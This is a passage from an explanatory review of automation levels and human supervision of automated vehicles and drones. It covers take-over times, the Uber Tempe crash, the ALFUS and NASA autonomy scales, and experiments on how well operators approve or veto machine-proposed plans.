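Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a take-over in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. The effect of urgency suggests that the times partly reflect how quickly drivers thought they had to act, not just how fast they could. Because of the effect of practice, these times should be applied with caution to real roads, where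 a driver may go months without a take-over and then face one unprepared.

The analysis also found that take-over times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer mean times. This variation matters because designers have to allow for the slowest drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that take-over times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that the standard deviation is half the mean. If the mean rose from 3 seconds to 6, the number of drivers needing more than 10 seconds would rise from about 3 in 1,000 to about 94 in 1,000, roughly 35 times as many.

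UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways (a Level 3 function), also uses a ten-second interval. Newer UN rules from 2026 cover automated driving more broadly. Under Regulation No. 157, when the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it may begin at once after a severe failure.

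The regulation requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt, and to look for signs of availability such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. The car must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning unless at least two such signs have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. These checks give the car a chance to detect that the driver is asleep before it needs the driver to take over.

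At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, takes about another 160 metres. For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand would therefore have to come more than half a kilometre before it. At the same speed, a stationary car that comes into view 200 metres ahead is about five and a half seconds away, so the system has to brake without waiting for the driver.

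### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

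| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software changed the classification several times, finally to a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It found that she was fully in the car's path and that steering around her was no longer possible |
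| 0.2 | The car began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The car changed its plan before the crash, but far too late. When the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, which made it harder to predict that she would keep crossing. After the plan to steer around her failed, the software suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

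The alert left the operator 0.2 seconds to react, less than a third of the shortest mean take-over time that Zhang and colleagues found. But the design relied on the operator to watch the road and intervene without an alert. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and she looked back at the road about one second before impact. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and not dealing with their tendency to become complacent.

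The SAE levels can hide this kind of dependence on a person. A test car for a future Level 4 service is already classed as Level 4, because the level is based on the design intent. SAE International explicitly considers it wrong to call such a car Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. But the test driver does the same job as a Level 2 driver and must pay the same constant attention.

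### When the car gives no warning

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied drivers who had to correct a car that gave no warning of its mistakes. Meaningful human control is the idea that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it serves, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does. The researchers examined whether drivers of a partly automated car feel they have such control, and whether their steering shows it.

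Twenty-four drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. The simulated car kept to 50 kilometres per hour, and the drivers had only a steering wheel. On every automated drive, the car behaved as if it had failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision that would happen unless the driver intervened.

The researchers compared two ways of sharing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, and each sensed the other's input as a force on the wheel. In traded control, the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver pushed hard enough. Once the driver had eased off for more than a second, it gradually took the steering back.

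Drivers who felt the car understood their intentions tended to have less conflict with it over the steering. They complained about a car that resisted them or seemed to want something different, and they liked gentle guidance toward where they already wanted to go. Legal authority to intervene may therefore be of little practical use if the driver has to struggle against the car's steering.

The experiment shows less about whether ordinary drivers would notice a silent failure. The researchers warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it tried to cause one on every automated drive. Each of these drives lasted less than two minutes, so nobody had time to become complacent. The participants were all aged between 23 and 36 and came from one university's student and research community. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their way of measuring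 control, not as general findings about drivers.

### Testing the handover

Designers can find some failed handovers before testing people in a simulator. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) use a computer model of human thinking to generate a driver's behaviour, and reduce it to a simpler model with a limited number of states. They treat driving as a game in which the automation must keep the car safe whatever this simplified driver does. If the automation has no winning strategy, the designers can give it more powers, such as emergency braking when a driver ignores an alert, or refine the driver model. A winning strategy guarantees safety only for behaviour that the model includes, so a real driver could still do something that makes the car unsafe.

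Tests with people have to measure more than reaction speed. The Department of Defense warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how well a person performs with an autonomous system, and that questionnaires about users' opinions aren't enough either. For example, a driver may grab the wheel within two seconds but steer into the next lane without checking it. A remote operator may respond quickly to one van but be overwhelmed when five need help at once after a network fault.

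The handover itself also needs tests, including some in which the expected person never responds. For a Level 3 car and a delivery van with a control room, such tests might look like this:

| What the person does | What testers need to find out |
|---|---|
| Takes over promptly | Whether the person understands the situation and keeps the vehicle stable |
| Takes the wheel, then lets go | Whether the automation notices that nobody is steering |
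| Answers after the van has already pulled over | Whether the van accepts an instruction that is out of date |
| Is asleep or has left the control room | Whether the vehicle detects this, and where it stops |

The last case, in which the control room does not answer, needs to be tested without anyone intervening. If a safety driver takes the wheel at that point, the test does not show what the vehicle would do on its own. On a closed track, testers can leave the request unanswered, let the vehicle carry on until it stops, and check whether it has stopped at the kerb or across a railway crossing.

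## Scales that grade what an unmanned vehicle can do alone, and the case against levels

Neither the ten-level scale nor the SAE levels record whether a vehicle can make a new plan. Around 2000, US military laboratories began to write scales that instead grade an unmanned vehicle by what it can do, and some of these list re-planning as a capability.

### The Air Force's control levels

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory described one such scale in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). He called an autopilot automatic because it carries out a plan exactly as programmed, whereas an autonomous guidance system can choose an action without outside influence. His autonomous control levels run from 0 to 10, and the table paraphrases what happens to the plan at each level.

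| Level | Clough's description | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | A remote pilot makes and changes it |
| 1 | Executes a preplanned mission | The aircraft flies the plan it took off with |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Someone re-plans off board, and the aircraft flies the uploaded plan |
| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | The aircraft compares its condition with the mission's needs and turns back if it falls short |
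| 4 | Adapts to faults and events | The aircraft re-plans its own trajectory |
| 5–6 | Coordination and cooperation between vehicles | Aircraft in a group fit their trajectories to one another |
| 7–10 | Knowledge of the battlespace, up to full autonomy | The aircraft work from increasingly broad goals |

On-board re-planning first appears at level 4, in response to events such as a fault in the aircraft or a change in its surroundings. At level 5 the planner also uses predicted conditions, so the aircraft can change course before an event occurs. An earlier Air Force chart, reproduced in Pentagon roadmaps, labelled level 4 "onboard route replan".

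A level 4 aircraft still carries out a tactical plan that someone else assigned. It can choose another route to the target area but not another target. Similarly, a level 4 delivery van could take a different street but couldn't decide to skip a customer.

Clough's scale grades the planner but doesn't specify who approves its plans. Each level also combines abilities that engineers can build separately. A van that planned excellent detours but couldn't compensate for a failing brake would fit no single level. Most of the descriptions from level 5 upward involve a group of vehicles, so a vehicle that works alone can hardly score above level 4, however good its planner is.

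### The three axes of ALFUS

In July 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a meeting of several US government agencies to look for a common scale. NIST lists the Air Force's levels among those that participants presented. The Army needed definitions within months for Future Combat Systems, a programme that included a large family of robotic vehicles.

The participants disagreed about what autonomy was. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*, the report on the meeting by Huang, Messina and Albus, records one proposal that autonomy is "having free will". But they did agree that a washing machine should not get a high level merely because it runs without help, although a scale that counted only human involvement would rank it above most military robots.

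The group's answer was Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presented the first version of its models after 17 workshops. ALFUS describes a vehicle on three axes: the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environment it can perform them in, and how independently of people it can do so. The group first called the second axis "environmental difficulty", but changed the name because difficulty seemed too subjective. The "level of autonomy" is the vehicle's position on the third axis alone, and the other two provide context.

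Mission complexity has four groups of metrics:

- the structure of the tasks, including how many subtasks the mission breaks into and how many decisions it involves
- collaboration, from none to joint work on a whole mission
- planning and analysis
- awareness of the situation, including how far ahead the vehicle can project it

The third group includes re-planning, which it calls "dynamic planning". An evaluator can measure how much variation in the mission the vehicle handles, what percentage of the mission it can perform without a plan made in advance, and how its plans compare with an operator's. The comparison requires a human plan for the same situation, so it takes the most work to collect and is probably the most informative.

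The central idea in environmental complexity is the "solution ratio", the number of choices open to the vehicle divided by the number that would meet its goals. In a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If the van reaches a junction with three exits that all lead to the customer, the ratio is 3/3, or 1. If a crew has closed one exit and another leads to a dead end, the ratio is 3/1, or 3. If no exit works, the ratio is infinite.

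The ratio ignores how hard it is to carry out the right choice. A wide bridge and one barely wider than the van have the same ratio if each is the only way across. The framework therefore adds a grade for clearance, from open space to a gap too narrow for the vehicle. It also accounts for how fast the surroundings change and how well the vehicle can recognise what is in them. Anyone using the metric needs to check which form of the ratio is meant, because the framework's summary table inverts it, so a low value there means a hard environment.

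Human independence is the axis closest to the ten-level scale. Its metrics include the share of mission time during which people intervene, the share of the plan they made beforehand, the kind of command they give (from a whole mission down to movements of a single motor) and their workload. Another metric ranks how the vehicle communicates with people. Near the bottom of the ranking, the vehicle offers a person a complete set of options; in the middle, it asks for approval; and at the top, it finds the right people and negotiates with them.

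To combine the scores, an evaluator breaks the mission into subtasks, scores the smallest ones on each metric, and averages upwards until each axis has a score. The framework gives an example from a reconnaissance mission. One subtask, moving to a position at a safe distance from the target, scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

An ordinary weighted average would instead divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. Under the framework's formula, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a ten-point scale. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to one, and recommended using only 0 and 1 until better rules existed.

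They also warn against averaging scores in some cases. If a vehicle's perception is poor, clever tactics are of little use, and the lower of the two scores describes it better than the mean. They considered combining the three axes into one number, but the group generally thought this would oversimplify. Adding the scores, for example, would give 15 both to a vehicle that does moderately complex work with moderate help (5 for mission, 5 for environment and 5 for independence) and to one that does simple work almost alone (2, 5 and 8).

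### Scoring the delivery van

The scores in this example are illustrative. They run from 0 to 10, and each axis has two equally weighted metrics. On the clear road, the van follows a route that a dispatcher chose. At the closure, it plans a detour and either waits for approval or proceeds without it.

| Axis and metric | Clear road | Closure, waits for approval | Closure, detours by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
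| Mission: dynamic planning | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Mission: number of decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Mission complexity** | **2** | **5** | **5** |
| Environment: solution ratio | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Environment: how hard it is to recognise what matters | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| **Environmental complexity** | **2** | **6** | **6** |
| Independence: time without human help | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Independence: share of the plan made on board | 3 | 7 | 7 |
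| **Human independence** | **6** | **6** | **8** |

The mission and environment scores rise at the barrier, even though the van and its software stay the same. Because most of the trip is on clear roads, a single score for all of it would hide the only part that tests the planner.

The van scores 6 for independence when it follows the dispatcher's route without help. It also scores 6 when it plans its own detour but needs permission to take it, because planning on board raises the score as much as waiting for a person lowers it. A reader therefore can't tell from this score alone whether the van needs approval for a new plan.

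The scores also would not separate approval from a veto, because the share of human time is the same if the dispatcher spends two minutes on the detour in either arrangement. ALFUS has a step for asking an operator's approval but none for acting unless the operator objects. Its summary table goes from a person who "approves decisions" to a vehicle that "informs humans". An unapproved change of plan therefore belongs in the upper part of the independence axis, but an unapproved change that a person could have stopped has no clear place. The group considered adding Sheridan's levels as a metric, which would have filled the gap, but left the matter for further study.

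The level also depends on the length of the period measured. If the stop at the barrier takes five minutes, the dispatcher's two minutes are 40% of it, within the table's middle range of 36 to 65%. Over an hour's trip, they are about 3%, close to the top level's "approaching zero" human interaction. Huang and colleagues distinguish a vehicle's nominal level from its level at a given moment, but they had not decided how to define either.

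ALFUS's vocabulary has been more influential than its scores. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), the second version of the ALFUS glossary, reports that several other standards for unmanned systems had cited or adopted the first version. Many of the metrics in the 2007 framework lacked finished scales.

Huang and colleagues also proposed that a mission's risk grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the vehicle has. Testing a claim like this requires comparing scores with results. *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014) did so for a different measure. It calculated how well a drone should track a target and compared the prediction with field tests.

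*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) proposes estimating a system's level of autonomy from its visible behavior while it runs. This would allow comparisons between systems whose designs are secret, including an opponent's. But a van whose dispatcher approves a detour within a second or two may look the same from the kerb as a van with no dispatcher.

### Deriving a level for each function

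Clough's scale and ALFUS both describe a vehicle that exists or has been specified. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center had to decide how much autonomy to build in while developing the Spacecraft Mission Assessment and Re-planning Tool, prototype flight-management software for a crewed spacecraft. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski set out their approach in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003). They objected that much of the existing work treated complete autonomy as every system's goal, instead of working out how autonomous each function should be.

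Their scale has eight levels each for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These four activities resemble the functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded. The levels for acting are roughly as follows.

| Level | Who carries out the decision |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The human, with the computer as a backup at level 2 |
| 3 | The computer, after the human approves |
| 4 | The computer, unless the human vetoes within a preset time |
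| 5 | The computer, unless the human vetoes within a time that depends on the context |
| 6 | The computer, which then informs the human and allows an override |
| 7 | The computer, which informs the human only if the context requires it, and still allows an override |
| 8 | The computer, with no human interaction |

Of the three scales, this one shows most clearly where human consent and veto fit. It also distinguishes vetoes with a preset time limit from those whose limit depends on context. Under a preset limit, a dispatcher might always have 20 seconds to stop a detour, while under a context-dependent limit the dispatcher might have a minute when the van is parked at the kerb and five seconds when it is blocking a junction.

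The NASA team used a questionnaire to set a level of autonomy for each function. Some questions were about how far the designers would trust the computer, and others were about whether more autonomy would be worth its cost. The answers set two limits on the level, and a sensible design stays within both.

Suppose the van's designers would trust it to take a detour and report afterwards, which is level 6. If testing the van to that standard costs more than the dispatcher's time is worth, the cost limit might be 4, and the van would take detours unless the dispatcher vetoed them in time. On the same trip, the trust limit for reordering deliveries that include urgent medicines might be 3, so the van would have to wait for approval before changing the order.

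Asking about each function shows the reasons for a level, so a later reviewer can challenge them. The level is still subjective, because the trust limit depends on the judgement of the people who fill in the questionnaire. A second team could reach a different answer about the same detour.

The NASA questionnaire sets a level at the design stage. Engineers would have to repeat it for each phase of the flight to allow for changes during a mission.

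### The Defense Science Board's advice to drop levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended abandoning levels. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, its report, reviewed many studies that the Department of Defense had paid for and called them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

According to the Board, developers had misread Sheridan's levels, which describe how a human and a machine are sharing work at a given moment. Developers had turned them into a roadmap in which each level was harder to reach than the last and a vehicle operated at one level for a whole mission. The Board objected, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had in 2000, that a single level cannot describe a job made up of several functions.

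The Board also argued that such roadmaps do practical harm. A programme that aims for a certain level builds the computer functions on the list and neglects the displays and tools that people need to work with them. When something unexpected happens, the armed forces have to add staff to fill the gaps. Talk of levels also encourages commanders to imagine machines with no limits, although the Board held that people supervise every system to some degree.

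These judgements come from experienced people who had examined many programmes, but are weaker as evidence about cause and effect. The Board also reports that rushed deployment left operators short of training and extra staff, so the levels may not have made the designs brittle.

Instead of levels, the Board proposed a framework with three views of a design. The first view is organized by who uses the autonomy, from the operator of one vehicle, to a team leader who plans and re-plans, to a mission commander. At the delivery company, the van steers itself, a dispatcher may handle the detour, and a manager decides what to do if the closure delays 50 vans.

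In the second view, the division of work may change during a mission, between launch, the main part and the return. A company might let its vans choose detours at midday but require approval near schools at the end of the school day.

The third view covers five trade-offs, in which more autonomy can improve one part of a system and damage another:

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
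|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in familiar situations, and resilience in new ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | The system stays with a wrong plan |
| Impact | Central and distributed action | Coordination becomes costly |
| Perspectives | Local and global views | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

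The second trade-off, in re-planning, is that a vehicle that follows its plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan is no longer valid. The National Research Council called this detection "plan diagnosis". None of the scales has a level for it, because they grade whether a vehicle can make a new plan, not whether it detects that it needs one.

The framework is better for finding design problems than for comparing vehicles. It doesn't give buyers a quick way to specify what a vehicle must do, and the ALFUS group wanted levels partly for that purpose. At the group's first meeting, some participants preferred named modes to numbers, because numbers suggest equal steps between levels. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers, as Huang and colleagues reported, and the group settled on a simple scale up to 10.

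Levels remained in use after 2012. The Mitchell Institute's *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing on military drones that work with crewed aircraft, assigns a level to each function of an imagined drone that carries extra missiles. For teaming, it rates Level 2, partial automation, as enough if the drone only has to exchange data with the flight leader. One of the institute's researchers called the car industry's levels a good starting point for aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed another scale, while admitting that each new one since about 2002 had added "more straw to the pile".

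### Whether autonomy is one quantity

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues made a more basic objection in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The first myth they list is that autonomy has a single dimension. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

A van may be self-sufficient without being self-directed, or the reverse. If it plans reliable detours but company rules require approval for each one, the company is wasting some of its ability. If it plans poor detours and may take them without approval, it is self-directed beyond its competence, which is more dangerous. A scale with a single "autonomy" number could give both vans about the same rating.

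People use "autonomous" to mean different things. An article in eVTOL News, which covers electric aircraft, defines an operation as autonomous if the user can only watch, but not if the user is willing and able to intervene in real time, however complex the task. By this definition, the same drone becomes autonomous when its supervisor is no longer willing to press the stop button. A washing machine that nobody could stop would also count as autonomous, which is the result the ALFUS group set out to avoid.

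In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an essay by David Kaber on the assumptions behind levels of automation, with replies from other researchers. Kaber had helped develop such levels himself, including a well-known set with Mica Endsley. He now questioned whether these frameworks could predict how people would perform with a given design, or only describe it.

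Endsley defended levels in her reply. She argued that designers have to decide how much of a task to give the machine, and that this decision affects the operator's workload and understanding of the situation whether or not anyone calls it a level. She treated the level as one important design choice among several, along with the interface and the timing of changes in control. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-function model, also defended levels. He argued that they had at least some predictive value, because experiments had linked higher degrees of automation to better routine performance and to poorer performance when the automation failed.

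Other replies were more critical. Christopher Miller warned that even a good set of levels loses information when it divides a continuous range into steps. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear plant control rooms, doubted that designers of such complex workplaces could rely on the models at all.

Endsley and the Board were partly discussing different uses of levels. Endsley's argument supports using a level to describe one choice about one function, such as whether a detour needs approval. The Board objected to giving an entire vehicle a single level and using it as a development target. Endsley's defence doesn't justify that practice, but the difference between consent and veto may still matter even if the Board's criticism is right.

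### Which objections the newer scales escape

| Objection | Clough's levels | ALFUS | NASA's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level cannot describe several functions | Applies | Partly avoided | Avoided |
| The division of work changes during a mission | Applies | Recognised but unresolved | Applies unless engineers repeat the analysis |
| More autonomy is not always better | Applies | Partly avoided | Avoided |
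| Ability differs from permission | Applies | Partly avoided | Partly avoided |
| Cooperation between people and machine goes ungraded | Applies | Applies | Applies |

NASA's method is the least open to the complaint about roadmaps, because applying its two limits can lead designers to stop at level 3. Under ALFUS, a low independence score can be the right choice for a difficult mission, but ALFUS defines the "highest" capability as the top of all three axes, so people may treat that combination as the goal.

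ALFUS comes close to separating ability from permission, as Bradshaw and colleagues wanted. Its mission and environment axes mostly concern what a vehicle can do, and its independence axis concerns how much the vehicle does without people. But the independence axis still mixes ability with permission, since a van may score low either because its planner is weak or because a rule requires approval. NASA's trust limit is meant to match permission to ability, but it works only if the designers know how good the planner is.

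None of the scales measures how well people and the machine work together. At the first ALFUS meeting, someone suggested that human and robot involvement should not be fractions that add up to one, because a well-designed exchange with a person might make the robot more capable. The 2007 framework still defines its "shared" level as an equal split of effort, to within about five percentage points. When a dispatcher tells the van that the flag worker is about to reopen the street, the van avoids a detour but gets a lower independence score.

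## What happens when a person must approve or veto the new plan

Researchers use experiments to test whether the person approving a vehicle's new plan would notice a bad one, because a scale of supervision levels can only record that approval is needed. Most of these experiments simulate drone control, with one operator supervising several aircraft while software proposes targets, routes or schedules. The researchers compare management by consent with management by exception.

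### Consent and exception in drone control

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had operators supervise up to four simulated drones by manual control, by consent and by exception. Consent gave the best performance and left operators with the best understanding of the situation, according to *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2006). Accounts conflict about a second study, which Ruff, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues ran in 2004. Cummings and Mitchell report no difference between the arrangements, but *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), which Mitchell also co-wrote, credits consent with an advantage in both studies. The evidence for consent from these two studies therefore comes mainly from the first.

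In 2009 Calhoun, Draper and Ruff used the ALOA drone simulation to compare three levels of automation for re-routing, with participants supervising either one drone or three. Participants took longer to finish the routing task when automation was high, because the routing aid sometimes made mistakes and they spent time checking its routes (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013, *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*).

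The extra time was not wasted, because checking is the operator's job, but it means a faster planner doesn't always lead to a faster decision. If the delivery van's software finds a detour in one second and the dispatcher takes 40 seconds to check it, the decision may take longer than if the dispatcher had picked a street unaided, which might have taken 30 seconds. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that the display should make the automation's reasons clear and the interaction with it efficient.

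Operators can also save time by checking less. In a later experiment with the same simulation, participants using the higher level of automation missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. At the lower level, where participants made more of the selections themselves, the router's reliability affected them less.

The later experiments also found a drawback to giving each function its own level of automation, as ALOA's designers and NASA's engineers wanted to do. When new imaging tasks arrived, participants first allocated them to drones and then re-routed the drones. They finished both steps faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a heavier workload found signs that people were acting on a false belief about which setting was in force. A dispatcher who must approve parcel swaps but only has a veto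 over routes could make the same mistake, and wait for a request to approve a new route that will take effect unless vetoed.

In another of these experiments, participants could set the level for an image-analysis task themselves. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the level at which they had to respond only if they wanted to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted people chose one that required their consent. If control room staff can choose the level, supervision may therefore differ between shifts.

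### How many mistakes people catch

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) counted the errors that people corrected. Each of the 41 participants supervised four simulated drones on four five-minute reconnaissance missions. The drones photographed soldiers along several roads, and either the participant or the software labelled each soldier as enemy, friendly or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a road without enemies for a convoy.

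| Arrangement | Who labels the target | Correct targets | Workload score | Distress score | Chose a wrong road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | The participant, after a suggestion | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | The software, once the participant confirms | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 of 41 |
| "Veto" | The software, and the participant can change it later | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 of 41 |

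Consent and "veto" led to significantly higher accuracy and lower workload and distress than the other two arrangements, but did not differ significantly from each other. Rebensky and colleagues' "veto" is level 7 on the ten-level scale, because the software acts first and the person can only correct it afterwards. Participants in that condition left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed. The researchers suggest that these participants had become complacent.

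In every mission the drones missed two of 26 targets, and in the three assisted arrangements the software also mislabelled two. Without human correction, the software would have got 22 right, or about 85%. If the accuracy score counts all 26 targets, the 89.1% scored by people working by consent is about 23 targets, which means they corrected, on average, only a little more than one of the four errors in a mission.

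These were favourable conditions for catching errors. The researchers had told participants that the software was about 90% reliable, and nobody had to stay alert for longer than five minutes at a time. They excluded six people as outliers, based on how much they trusted the software and how often they took their own photographs. Control rooms may particularly need to know about operators who are unusually trusting.

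### Vetoing an attack

Cummings and Mitchell tested a true veto. Twelve participants, three at each of four levels of support, supervised four drones that attacked targets on a schedule. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Chat messages occasionally removed a target from the list, and the operator then had to make sure no drone attacked it.

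Each participant did one session with 7 unexpected events that called for re-planning and one with 13. Across all four levels, participants destroyed one wrong target in total in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. There were nominally two chances to make this error in each quieter session and three in each busier one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%.

Operators with the veto had the best understanding of current events but destroyed more wrong targets than operators at the two intermediate levels. Cummings and Mitchell interpret this as possible automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's proposal without looking for evidence against it. The support for this is weak because the difference between levels was not statistically significant, and the manual group, who had no automatic firing to rely on, also made more of these errors than the intermediate groups.

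Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe the same tendency in an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues with four to eight combat drones. Operators began "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" and attacked more things that were not targets. The system required their consent, so asking for explicit approval doesn't by itself prevent automation bias.

The review also cites the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot was operating by exception, and its crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, so even a crew that distrusted the computer would have had little to check it against. The crews also lacked training in a very complex system.

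### Why pilots approve plans they have not understood

Olson and Sarter studied this problem with airline pilots in *Management-by-Consent in Human–Machine Systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict. Either an instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out in an unsuitable way.

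The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the proposed action go ahead. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do next.

People check for the changes they expect. Suppose the van proposes a detour by Mill Lane, and the new plan also moves a pharmacy delivery to the end of the round to make up time. A dispatcher who expects only a change of street checks the street, finds it suitable and approves the plan without checking the delivery. A display that listed every difference between the old plan and the new one would help, though a long list takes time to read.

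### What operators add to a planner

Besides catching errors, a person might improve a plan that is already workable. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) tested this with one operator supervising three drones, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, dividing the tasks among themselves by bidding. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, could add areas to search, and had to approve each new plan and each weapon release.

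The planner could usually find a better plan every ten seconds. The researchers held these plans back and alerted the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times in a ten-minute session. They compared the results with those of a "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every proposal and never added a search.

| Measure | Difference made by operators who worked with the planner |
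|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant gain at 120 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Operators helped most with tasks that required judgement about the wider area. The software could plan a search path only a few waypoints ahead, while a person could see that a distant corner of the map had gone unsearched. Tracking depended on fast calculations about several moving objects, and the software already kept track of its targets between 79% and 99% of the time. Destroying a target followed clear rules once an operator had identified it as hostile.

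The 50% figure comes from only 9 of the 31 participants, those who looked at new plans when prompted, and they performed significantly better than the other 22. It therefore shows what cooperative operators can achieve, not what a typical one does. The nine changed about 30% of the proposed plans, but they could also add searches of their own, which the obedient operator never did. Some of their gain over the obedient operator may have come from giving the planner better goals, and a dispatcher who could only answer yes or no might add much less.

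Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) analysed the wider group in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* and found that frequent prompts could raise workload and make the whole system perform worse. Poor results were associated with disagreement about when to consider a new plan and with negative attitudes to drones in general. The nine cooperative operators, by contrast, were busy only 44% of the time on average, and this did not differ significantly between the three intervals.

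Some plan changes are probably not worth interrupting a person to approve. Cummings, How and colleagues point out that a planner that proposes new plans treats even a 1% improvement as a better plan. If a dispatcher needs 20 seconds to review a change that saves the van 10 seconds, the van should keep its old route. A designer can set a minimum improvement for optional changes and still let the van report a blocked street immediately.

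In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, one operator faced with too many events concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. The computer's help could also add to operators' workload. A display that warned of upcoming busy periods led to the worst scores in the sessions with more re-planning, because operators kept asking to postpone attacks and neglected what was happening at the time.

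*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to a yes-or-no answer. When a driver intervenes, or the car's planner is uncertain, an AI model infers what the driver wants and chooses the driver's plan, the car's plan or a combination. In a survey, people agreed with 92% of its choices. The survey measured whether the choices look sensible to someone judging them afterwards, and gives little evidence of whether a driver would notice a bad one in traffic.

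### Better routine performance, worse recovery

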